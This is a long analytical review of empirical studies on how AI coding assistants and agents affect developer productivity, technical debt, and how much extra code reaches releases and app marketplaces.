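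The study also provides an unusually clear example of selection. Copilot users committed more than twice as often as non-users, but they had done so in the year before anyone had Copilot, so a manager who looked only at the second year could have credited the tool with the whole difference. All 25 users said that their productivity had stayed the same or risen, although many were committing less than before, and their perceived improvement was not significantly related to the change in their commits. Some said that Copilot spared them dull work or made the day flow better, which commit counts would not capture.

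At NAV IT, the number of Copilot users rose from 100 to 250 by May 2025, even though measured output hardly changed. Some developers in the division had tried Copilot and stopped, so this net increase does not show what share of users kept using it.

The other study covers more people but measures characters typed, which is further from finished work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used records from JetBrains code editors to compare 400 people who used the company's AI assistant with 400 who never did, from October 2022 to September 2024. Each month, AI users typed on average 587 more characters than the month before, while non-users typed 75 more. By the end of the two years, AI users were typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, and non-users about 1,700 more.

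Deletions, which include undoing a change, also grew faster among AI users, by 102 a month compared with fewer than 8 among non-users. AI users made about one extra deletion for every six extra characters they typed, compared with one for every ten among non-users. Some of the added text was later deleted, though people also delete code when they improve it. Debugging sessions held steady among AI users and declined slightly among non-users.

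Sergeyuk and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused any of this, and two features of the design make the study a poor test of whether an early rise in output fades. They fitted a straight line through each group's 24 months of data, which can show a steady rise or fall but not a jump followed by a decline. They also counted people as AI users only if they used the assistant in every month from April to October 2024, which excludes anyone who tried it and gave up. Some of the non-users may also have been using ChatGPT or another tool outside the editor.

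The researchers spoke to two people who had stopped using AI tools. One complained of wasting time on finding the right prompt. The other preferred to take responsibility for his own code rather than study someone else's solution and convince himself that it was correct. Both had decided that directing or checking the tool was not worth the effort, and neither described a novelty wearing off. For people who reach that view, stopping may well be the productive choice.

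## Do later gains come from practice or from better models?

Developers who took up Claude Code early saw their productivity gain shrink and then recover. By the time it recovered, they had months of practice, but Anthropic had also released stronger models. The cause of the recovery matters to anyone paying for the tools. A developer who has learned to use an agent well keeps that skill and may be able to use it with another tool. If a better model raised her output instead, she loses the gain if she stops paying, further gains depend on suppliers improving their models, and her employer's rivals can buy the same model on the same day.

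### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineering staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code with no limit on seats or tokens. It gave the researchers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of how much each developer used the tools. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case for AI tools, not as a typical firm.

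Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in January to April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company therefore reached its target in the tenth month. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by a factor of 2.15, so changes in staff do not explain the rise.

When a manager turns a measure into a target, people may raise the number without doing more work. The easiest way to do that here would be to split each change into several pull requests. The median pull request instead grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that splitting does not explain the increase. Routine chores do not seem to explain it either. He et al. sorted the pull requests by title and branch name and estimated that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.1 times as many for new features and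 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many overall.

Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, since developers were active on about 15 days a month, up from 14. The timing is also evidence against developers gaming the target. Everyone faced it from the same day, but output rose by only about 10% after the announcement, not counting the rise that came as each developer started using AI.

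These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software. Pull requests may be bigger only because AI writes wordier code. A third of the pull requests fit no category, and the researchers had no issue tracker to show whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Each reviewer's load also doubled.

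### How much of the rise came from AI

Other things changed at the company over those months too, so He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing developers whose AI use changed with developers there whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. This includes a rise of about 12% when a developer starts using AI. The remaining factor of about 1.31 is associated with accumulated use, measured as the number of lines AI had written for that developer up to the previous month.

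The remaining factor of about 1.43, which takes the rise from 1.46 to the full 2.09, came in early 2026 among both users and non-users of AI. Some of it may also be due to AI, for instance through automated reviewers or tools missing from the logs. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5, if none of this shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did.

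The researchers also followed the gain month by month after each developer's first use of AI. They did this with their main method and with a stricter one, and the table shows output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI:

| Months after first use | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| Stricter method | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

The gain lasted nine months but did not climb steadily, and most of it was there after one month. Hao He, the lead researcher, also led a study of Cursor in open-source projects that used the same kind of comparison, but there the gain had gone by the third month. The difference therefore probably comes from the tools, the developers or the company's unlimited budget, not from the method.

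The gain can level off so early and still grow with accumulated use largely because the researchers' formula ties output to the logarithm of AI-written lines. Each tenfold increase in lines goes with only about 6% more pull requests. Under that formula, the first thousand lines account for well over half of the accumulated-use part of a typical user's gain in April 2026. Other formulas fit the data about as well, and with them the overall estimate ranges from 1.40 to 1.59.

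The stricter method addresses a known weakness of difference-in-differences. When people adopt a tool at different times, the usual calculation partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, which distorts the result if the tool is still raising the early adopters' output. He and colleagues tried two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. The average gain over the whole period was 14% with one and 18% with the other, compared with 22% with their usual method. Neither of the lower figures is clearly distinguishable from zero.

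These stricter estimates are probably too low. They rely on a small comparison group, because almost everyone had adopted AI by early 2026, and some developers in that group had used AI too. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company had labeled as AI-written. Still, the estimates vary enough that 1.46 is best read as one plausible figure, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

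### Accumulated use and learning

Gains depended heavily on how much developers used AI. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. The number of months since a developer's first use fit the data less well than the number of AI-written lines, and the researchers found no clear sign of a steady monthly improvement.

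This pattern would fit people getting better with practice, since daily users practice more than weekly users. But the same pattern could appear even if nobody learned anything. A developer who joins a large new project in January will probably write more code with AI that month and open more pull requests in February. Her accumulated lines and her output both rise because of the project. To keep a single busy month from directly raising both measures, He and colleagues used the accumulated total from the previous month, and they also allowed for each developer's usual pace. Neither step accounts for a busy period that lasts several months, or for a developer who becomes keener on her job. The researchers therefore call the link an association and rely on its direction more than its size.

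Even if heavy use does raise output, the reason may not be skill. A developer who hands twice as many tasks to an agent may get more done without getting any better at delegating. Unlike a gain from skill, a gain from heavier use lasts only while the company keeps paying for that use. Average spending on Claude Code at the company rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, so developers were using more AI.

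The heavy users' output is also evidence against slow learning, since it had roughly tripled by the first month after adoption and stayed near that level through the ninth. Some of them may have practiced earlier, because 87 of the 451 adopters had an AI-labeled pull request from before their first recorded use. The researchers also sorted people into heavy and light users by what they did after adoption, so a burst of productive work could have put someone in the heavy group.

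There is some separate evidence that practice helps, though little of it concerns coding. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who had used Claude for longer brought it more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the difference in success was about 4 percentage points after Anthropic controlled for task type, model choice and country. Claude judged from the transcripts whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic also compared different people at one time, so part of the gap may exist because people who got poor results stopped using Claude. In any case, a 4-point difference is far too small to account for a threefold rise in output.

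### When a new model arrives

Demirer and colleagues tried to separate practice from better models by following only people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. Everyone in such a group has about the same experience on any given date, so a sudden change when a supplier releases a new model is unlikely to come from learning. The Claude Code group started in mid-2025. Their gain fell and then held steady while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on November 24. People who adopted Copilot's autocomplete in mid-2022 showed no such late rise, and the model behind autocomplete did not change while the researchers were following them. Based on this contrast, Demirer and colleagues credit the Claude Code group's recovery to better models rather than learning.

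The evidence is suggestive but thin. The data for the Claude Code group end in December, so the rise is based on only a few weeks with Opus 4.5. Developers may also have spent those weeks trying out the new model, as they had with the tool itself. Autocomplete is a poor comparison because there is so little to learn that a flat trend would be likely even if agent users were learning a great deal.

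Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of Cursor in which weekly messages to agents rose 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with most of the increase on more complex tasks. People may therefore have produced more partly because a better model led them to use the tool more, and a firm that pays by use would pay for the extra use.

He and colleagues looked for a similar effect at their company and found none. They tested whether developers who used AI pulled further ahead of non-users after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The extra gain was about 18% after Sonnet 4.5 and nothing after Opus 4.5. After Opus 4.6, users lost about 22% relative to non-users. None of these figures is reliably different from zero. As a check, they tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model appeared, and got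 a gain of about 10%.

Both findings can be true, because the two teams used different comparison groups. Demirer et al. compared AI users with figures from a year earlier, when nobody had Opus 4.5, so their estimate includes everything the new model added. He et al. compared users with non-users in the same month, so their estimate leaves out any gain the two groups shared. Suppose Opus 4.5 raised output by 20% among both AI users and supposed non-users, because many of the latter were using AI outside the logs. The company's output would have risen by 20%, but He et al. would have measured no gain.

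Their test could also have missed a model's effect because it adjusted for accumulated use. If a better model leads developers to hand over more work, AI writes more lines for them, and the calculation attributes the result to accumulated use instead of to the model. The logs did not record which model anyone was using, and few non-users were left after Opus 4.6, when only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use. He and colleagues do not claim that the models made no difference. The share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5, and the rise in output that users and non-users shared came soon afterward, as one would expect if a better model had helped everyone at once.

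The best evidence on models is METR's randomized trial of November 2026, in which people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review published a few months before the trial, had found no study that varied the model while holding developers' experience and task difficulty constant. The trial shows that a better model can greatly speed up at least one kind of work, but not whether developers would have made a similar gain by practicing longer with the old one.

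By contrast, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found that its pooled estimate of the gain did not rise as models improved. It added studies from 2022 to 2025 in order of publication, and the average settled at about a third of a standard deviation, a small effect. The paper interprets this as a sign that neither stronger models nor greater skill with AI is the main driver of the gains. But a running average responds slowly to new results. If ten early studies found an effect of 0.33 and five later ones found 0.60, the pooled figure would rise only to 0.42. The later studies may also have set harder tasks, and the series ends before the models of 2026.

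Better models probably explain more of the late gains than practice does. A randomized trial supports the effect of better models, while the evidence for practice is mostly that heavy users produce more. But much of a new model's benefit seems to come from heavier use, so output rises more than output per dollar.

### Are slow returns a sign of investment?

Besides practice and better models, economists also attribute late gains to the time firms need to reorganize around a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, like steam power, electricity or computing, spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Firms usually have to train staff, redesign their processes and build new systems before they get much out of it, and economists call this spending complementary investment. Factories took about a generation to benefit fully from electricity, because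 their owners first had to rethink how to lay them out.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this investment also distorts the statistics. Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever growth in output remains after they subtract the contributions of extra labor and capital:

*productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)*

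New machines count as capital, but training and redesigned processes mostly do not. Suppose ten people in a firm of 100 spend a year building a new way of working. Output falls from 100 to 90 while measured labor stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm has built something valuable. The next year, the ten return to ordinary work and the new system makes everyone 5% more productive. Output rises from 90 to 105, so measured productivity rises by 17%.

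The J-curve is this error in measured productivity growth, which is too low at first and too high later. The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if hidden investment related to computer hardware and software were counted.

People who sell or advise on AI often use the term more loosely, to mean a real drop in performance followed by a rise. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) forecasts that companies will see a temporary dip while developers learn the tools, check the code that AI writes and adapt their testing and approval systems. The report does not specify how deep the dip will be or how long it will last.

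The company that He and colleagues studied did not show that dip. Its developers opened about a quarter more pull requests in the first month after they started using AI, and their output stayed higher. If learning had taken much of their time, they should have opened fewer. The company could still have made a hidden investment of the kind Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, because pull request counts would miss most of the work of anyone who spent the year setting up automated review or teaching colleagues.

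He and colleagues see a closer match in the later months. The company met its target only after ten months, and by then it had rebuilt its review process around AI and its managers had gone back to writing code. AI raised managers' output by 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for the other grades. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, where it was not clearly different from zero. Complementary investment could explain this difference, since the newer code uses more modern technology and a firm would have to spend money to modernize its old code. But METR's 2025 trial also used large, old projects, and the slowdown it found probably came partly from knowledge that only the maintainers had. Modernizing the code would not necessarily give the model that knowledge.

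The company's new review process and Anthropic's new models arrived within months of each other, so either could have caused the shared rise of early 2026. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare several companies that used the same models but prepared for them differently, because every developer at this company worked under the same budgets, training and review rules.

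## Does AI-written code slow projects down later?

Suppose the invoicing program already has three functions that format dates, and an agent adds a fourth. The new function works, and a reviewer approves it. A year later, someone who wants to change the date format has to find and edit all four. Programmers call this technical debt, because it saves time now but adds work later. If AI tools add debt faster than a team clears it, the gain in output could shrink even while everyone keeps using the tools well.

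### Two fast months with Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this effect in 806 GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. Cursor lets a project keep a file of standing instructions for the AI, and the researchers used the date that file was first committed as the adoption date. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that never added such a file but had the same main language and a similar history of activity. They then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences on monthly records up to August 2025.

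In the month of adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months. On average across all the months after adoption, lines added rose by 29% and commits by 3%, though the increase in commits could easily be due to chance.

The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, which inspects code without running it, warns about likely faults and scores how hard the code is to follow. Projects that adopted AI had 30% more warnings and 42% more complexity than expected, and both stayed high after the burst of new code ended. Duplicated code did not clearly increase.

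Both measures are totals for the whole project, so they would stay high even if everyone had stopped using Cursor in the third month, unless someone cleaned up the code. The lasting rise shows that teams did not clear the debt, but not that they kept adding to it.

Much of the debt was minor. In a sample of the warnings, the average project's new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 a month, while logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 and security problems from 1.8 to 3.8. The sample has no comparison group, so it gives only a rough idea of what changed.

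The rise in warnings and complexity is also less certain than the burst of output. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other versions of difference-in-differences:

| Effect of adopting Cursor | Main method | Conventional method | Cohort method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Commits | +3% | +18% | −1% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% |

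The conventional method can give distorted results when projects adopt a tool at different times. The other two methods avoid this. The cohort method estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results. The averaged estimate shows no increase in warnings or complexity.

He and colleagues note that many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, which makes the cohort estimates noisy. But noise alone does not explain the gap, because the plausible ranges for complexity do not overlap. They are about +27% to +57% with the main method and −23% to +20% with the cohort method. The main method also adjusts for changes over time, such as growth in project size, while the cohort method adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption. Statisticians disagree about when such adjustments help, and the researchers advise caution about their quality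 results.

### How much of the fade can debt explain?

He and colleagues fitted a second model to test whether debt slows projects down. It predicts how many lines a project will add next month from its recent output, its complexity, whether it has adopted Cursor, and features such as its age and number of contributors. Complexity may slow coding, but heavy coding also adds complexity, so the model uses complexity figures from earlier months, which later coding cannot have caused.

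The model works in logarithms, and its coefficient for complexity is −0.718. This means that

*output multiple = (complexity multiple)^−0.718*

Doubling complexity therefore multiplies output by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, a 39% fall. The coefficient for warnings is −0.588, so doubling warnings cuts output by 33%. He et al. report larger falls, of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these do not follow from their coefficients.

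The larger figures also conflict with the researchers' own break-even calculation. In this model, Cursor by itself raises output by 184%, to 2.84 times its former level, and they calculate that complexity would have to rise by 328% to cancel the gain. That calculation is correct for a coefficient of −0.718. If doubling complexity cut output by 64.5%, a rise of only 100% would cancel the gain.

Complexity rose by 42%, which by this formula lowers output by 22%. The 30% rise in warnings lowers it by 14%. The two losses come from separate models and probably overlap, so adding them would count some technical debt twice.

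Losing 22% of output would matter to a company paying for the tools, but it is far too small a loss to wipe out a gain that started at several times normal output. He and colleagues also doubt that technical debt alone explains why the gain faded. They think developers probably used Cursor less once the novelty wore off and they had met the tasks it handled badly, although they had no usage records to test this. Some of the early gain may have had little to do with AI, since Demirer and colleagues saw a similar spike when developers adopted Docker.

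The 22% estimate is uncertain. It could be too high because a nearly finished project tends to be complex and to need few new lines, which the estimate may wrongly count as a slowdown caused by debt. It could also be too low, since a fix in tangled code may take a week and add only three lines, which makes lines added a poor measure of the time lost to debt.

Most of the extra complexity came from the projects having more code, so a team that wrote the same amount by hand would have added most of it too. Projects that adopted Cursor were only 9% more complex than projects that grew in a similar way without it.

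### Which flaws stay in the code

The harm from technical debt also depends on how soon someone removes it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced individual flaws through 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. They collected about 302,600 commits that named one of five AI tools as an author or left a similar trace. They ran checking programs on the code before and after each commit, then looked for each new flaw in the latest version of the project.

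About 9% of the commits introduced at least one flaw. Those commits introduced 484,366 flaws in total, an average of more than 17 each. Nearly 90% of the flaws were code smells, such as catching every error and ignoring it, which make code harder to maintain but do not break it. Another 6% were mistakes that could make the program fail, and 5% were security weaknesses.

The researchers could trace 464,900 of the flaws, and 22.7% of these were still present in the latest version:

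| Time since the flaw appeared | Flaws traced | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 23% |

Old flaws are about as likely to survive as recent ones. If teams cleaned up steadily, old flaws would be much less likely to survive. This suggests that teams remove most flaws within weeks or a few months and leave the rest alone, although the age groups also differ in their projects and tools. For example, the coding agent Devin used a variable that did not exist in a web-scraping program called Firecrawl, and the maintainers fixed it after 42 days. In another project, Devin wrote a web request with no time limit in December 2024, and it was still there when the researchers checked in 2026.

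The true survival rate may well be higher than 22.7%. Liu and colleagues count a flaw as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the file, even for unrelated reasons. They also searched every branch, so a flaw on a branch that never reached the main code would probably count as gone too. Two of the researchers also checked a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the reported flaws were false alarms.

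The study does not compare AI commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Earlier research found that code smells in human-written code also last a long time. The 22.7% figure therefore shows that AI creates lasting technical debt, but not that it creates more than people do for the same amount of work.

The same AI commits removed 439,817 old code smells and added 432,748, so they slightly improved the code on this measure. But they added more serious faults than they removed, both correctness errors and security weaknesses, and they added about one and a half times as many security weaknesses as they removed. The near-balance on code smells is hard to reconcile with the 30% rise in warnings in the Cursor projects. The difference may be partly because the Cursor projects were smaller, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars. Projects with at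 least 100 stars may review changes more strictly.

### When an agent is the first AI tool

If debt caused the fade, projects that take on similar amounts of it should fade in similar ways. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) provides a test of this. All three researchers had also worked on the Cursor study, and they used nearly the same method here, but on projects that began accepting pull requests from coding agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. They dated adoption to the month of the first such pull request.

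They split the adopters in two. In 401 agent-first projects, they found no sign that anyone had used an AI code editor. In 117 editor-first projects, developers had set up a tool such as Cursor or Copilot before the first agent pull request. The researchers compared each group with projects that had the same history of AI editors:

| Average effect of adopting an agent | Agent-first projects | Editor-first projects |
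|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agent-first projects added about three times as many lines as expected in the month of adoption. Six months later, they were still adding at least 49% more than expected, though their complexity had also risen by about 49%. By the Cursor study's formula, a 49% rise in complexity reduces output by about a quarter, so technical debt could have been slowing these projects even while they added well over the expected number of lines.

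Editor-first projects made slightly more commits for about three months, then fell behind their comparison group. By the sixth month they were making about 35% fewer commits and adding 61% fewer lines. Technical debt left by the AI editors could have caused this. But the projects may instead have had less to gain from a second AI tool, or may have adopted agents during a busy period that then ended. The comparison group also had only 73 projects.

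Their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents cannot have caused that. Agarwal and colleagues found a few such early differences and describe them as a limitation of their design. The editor-first projects were also more popular and busier, with a median of 740 pull requests compared with 122, so their reviewers may have had less capacity to handle many new changes. The contrast between the two groups may therefore be due as much to the kind of project as to the order in which it adopted the tools.

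The researchers also included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests, which leaves out teams that gave up on agents after a few tries. The Cursor study required only one instruction file. This difference alone would make the gains from agents look more durable than those from Cursor.

Code complexity rose by similar amounts in the Cursor projects and the agent-first projects, but output fell back to normal only in the Cursor projects. This is evidence that technical debt was not the main reason the gains faded.

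### Handing the code to someone else

Warnings and complexity scores only predict maintenance problems, while an experiment can measure them directly. In late 2024, Borg, Hewett and colleagues had 76 developers add a feature to a small recipe program written in Java, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without (*Echoes of AI*, 2025). They then randomly assigned the resulting programs to 75 new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

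The new developers took a median of 136 minutes with the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with the other code. The difference could easily be chance, because the plausible range runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. The finished programs scored almost the same for quality, 8.49 out of 10 for those that began with AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others, and tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

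This is the only randomized evidence on whether AI-assisted code is harder to change, and it shows no sign that it is. But the range of plausible effects still includes a slowdown of about a fifth. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second stage finished it, and most developers in the first stage chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those who used it relied mainly on Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody had an agent do the whole task.

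The experiment could also miss the kind of debt that the Cursor study measured. Borg and colleagues scored the average quality of the code, while He and colleagues added up the complexity of the whole project. Average quality can be high even when the next developer has far more code to read. For example, one developer in the first stage used AI to add 10,788 lines, most of them comments, tests and a styling library, and earned that stage's second-highest quality score.

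A single change to a program of about 2,500 lines also leaves little time for debt to build up. One possible sign of debt was that 55% of the developers who received AI-assisted code made an overcomplicated section worse, compared with 31% of the others. But 20% of those developers also removed such a section, compared with 9% of the others.

Everyone in the second stage was new to the code, so the experiment could not show whether using AI leaves developers with a weaker grasp of their own code. Borg and colleagues call this cognitive debt and leave it to later research. It could be a large problem on long-lived projects, where the same people often make successive changes.

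### Why projects fade and people do not

The Cursor projects were back to normal after two months, but Demirer and colleagues found that people who adopted Claude Code were still committing far more code after six months. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study follows projects and the second follows people. If a developer uses the tool to start two programs of her own, her output rises, but the output of the project where she first installed it does not.

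Contributors who don't use Cursor also dilute the effect. If three people do equal work on a project and one of them adopts Cursor and makes 30% more commits, the project's commits rise by only 10%. He and colleagues' estimate for commits has a plausible range of about −6% to +12%, so a gain of that size is possible. But dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern was much the same in projects where the people who edited the Cursor file made at least 80% of the commits.

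The comparison groups also differ. Demirer and colleagues used one from a year earlier, while the Cursor study compared projects with others in the same months, when many developers were probably already using Copilot or ChatGPT. The Cursor study therefore measures only what Cursor added to those tools. As developers in its comparison group took up agents during 2025, the measured gain would have shrunk even if Cursor had stayed just as useful. This probably explains little of the decline, since the gain vanished within two months and the results barely changed when the researchers left out data from after June 2025.

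Better tools may explain more. Most of the projects adopted Cursor when its best models were about as good as those in METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The lasting gains from Claude Code and in the agent-first projects came later. But projects showed much the same pattern whether they adopted Cursor before or after it had an agent mode, so adding that mode did not by itself make the gain last.

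The biggest difference may be how much people used the tools. An instruction file shows that someone set Cursor up, but it doesn't show whether anyone was still using it in the third month. Researchers did have usage logs at the company that set out to double its output, where heavy users tripled their output and light users gained nothing. The company's extra code also caused no obvious problems later, since the share of pull requests that developers reverted did not rise. If many of the Cursor projects had become light users by the third month, their output would have returned to normal whatever state the code was in, and the warnings from the first two months would have remained.

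## How much of the extra code reaches users?

The gains described so far come almost entirely from the early steps of software production, before anything reaches a customer. Pass-through is the share of a gain in code writing that shows up in finished software that people use. If an agent doubles a team's commits and the team ships 20% more releases, a fifth of the gain has passed through.

### From lines of code to releases

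Demirer and colleagues estimated the gain at each step from lines of code to releases. The table shows the rise 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with Docker, which contains no AI, for comparison:

| Rise after adoption | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
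| Docker | 183% | 23% | 22% | 4% | 12% |

Pass-through from commits to releases is about 28% for autocomplete and 19% for agents. Pass-through from lines of code to releases is under 5% for both, but that figure exaggerates the loss. When the researchers split developers into ten groups by how many lines they had written before, agents raised lines by about 13,000% in the least active group and lowered them by 3% in the most active. The 741% average increase in lines therefore comes largely from people who had been writing very little code.

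Releases rose 59% among developers whose projects had previously released least often and did not change among those whose projects had released most often. The busiest developers had produced little extra code, so there was little to lose between writing it and releasing it.

Releases rose by 12% among Docker adopters, slightly more than the 10% among autocomplete users. The increase among agent users was 8 points larger than among Docker adopters, but that difference is within the margin of error. Docker may itself help people publish software, since packaging a program is part of releasing it, so subtracting the full 12% from the AI tools' increases would probably understate their effect. Still, the 10% increase is very weak evidence that autocomplete led to any extra releases.

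The 20% for agents also combines very different results. Releases rose by 38% among people who took up GitHub's cloud agent and by 29% among those who took up Claude Code, but by only about 1% with Copilot's agent mode. They did not rise among Codex users, even though those users made 94% more commits of their own. As with commits, some of the gap may reflect who chose each tool.

The release figure is also an indirect measure. Each week, Demirer and colleagues took the projects a developer had committed to in the past twelve weeks and counted how many published a release. A project that published five releases in a week counts only once, which could hide some of the gain. But a developer who makes a small fix to a colleague's busy project gets credit for its releases, so spreading her work over more projects can raise her count. The sample also excludes people with no earlier releases, so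 it leaves out those who shipped their first program because of AI.

Commits jumped immediately, while the gain in releases built up gradually. This is consistent with a delay between writing code and shipping it. The gain in releases may still have been growing when the measurements stopped at 30 weeks.

### The bottleneck model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage of development combines the output of the previous stage with people's effort. Someone has to assemble lines of code into a working change, review the change and decide when the program is ready to release. If AI multiplies the code but people can do no more of this work than before, much of the extra code doesn't reach users.

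The size of the loss depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Above one, enough of one input can make up for having very little of the other. The researchers estimate that the elasticity is 0.25 for software, so if human effort became 1% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm that minimizes its costs would reduce its ratio of human effort to AI output by only 0.25%.

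An illustration with invented weights shows what this implies. Suppose that AI-assisted output *X* and human effort *H* matter equally, both start at 1, and

*total output = (0.5 X⁻³ + 0.5 H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Suppose *X* rises to 2.8, the 180% gain in commits that the researchers get by adding up all three generations of tools, while *H* stays at 1. *X*⁻³ then falls to about 0.046, the sum inside the brackets falls from 1 to 0.523, and total output rises to 1.24, a gain of 24%. If *X* grew without limit, its term would vanish and total output would approach 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so no amount of extra AI output could raise the total by more than 26%.

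Doubling *X* again, to 5.6, would add less than 2 percentage points to the 24% gain. Raising *H* by 10% instead would take the gain to 36%. In this example, a firm that already has plenty of AI-written code would gain far more from freeing up reviewers than from generating more code.

The limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. With the same equal weights, output could grow at most twofold at an elasticity of 0.5 and eightfold at 0.75.

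The researchers' own calculation has six stages instead of one, and at each stage it gives a weight of about 0.75 to the output of the stage before. The rule for each stage is

*(gain after)⁻³ = 0.75 × (gain before)⁻³ + 0.25*

where a gain of 228% counts as 3.28. Starting from that figure for autocomplete and applying the rule five times gives:

| Autocomplete | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
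|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

The researchers chose the model's two parameters to fit these five numbers, so the close match does not test the model. Applying the rule to agents is more informative. Under the model, a tool that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by less than 10%. Agents raised them by 20%, and raised files, commits and pull requests by roughly three times what the model predicts. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with the later stages, for example by assembling changes across several files.

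There are good reasons not to rely on the 0.25 figure. Docker adopters' gains also fall steeply, from 183% for lines to 23% for commits, even though Docker doesn't write code. Part of the decline may therefore come from the measures themselves, including the huge percentage gains in lines among people who started near zero. The researchers call their model highly stylized and its parameters suggestive. The model also holds human effort fixed at every later stage, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

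Developers do seem to be shifting their effort from writing code to checking it. Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart. The engineers described this shift, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Self-reports of time are unreliable in this field, but such a shift would let more of the extra code reach users than the fixed-effort model predicts.

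### More apps, no more use

Releases on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also collected data on four software marketplaces up to May 2026. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled, and added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months. Apple does not publish download counts, so for iPhone and iPad apps they counted ratings.

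| Marketplace | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, spring 2026 | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | flat |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | falling, as before |
| SourceForge | no clear change | no clear change | not reported |

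The timing broadly fits the spread of agents. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling since 2020 but stopped falling in early 2025, and the number on Apple's App Store began to climb steeply that year. Growth in Chrome extensions (small browser add-ons) began in 2024, before agents. The researchers suggest that older AI tools may have been enough for such simple programs. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, shows no acceleration.

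Total use of new apps did not rise, even though there were far more of them. The new apps may be worse, perhaps because AI makes it easy to publish an app without polishing it or testing it on customers. They may also be just as good but harder to find, since search rankings and people's spare time do not grow with the number of apps. The data fit both explanations, and a year of agent use may be too short for good new apps to gain users.

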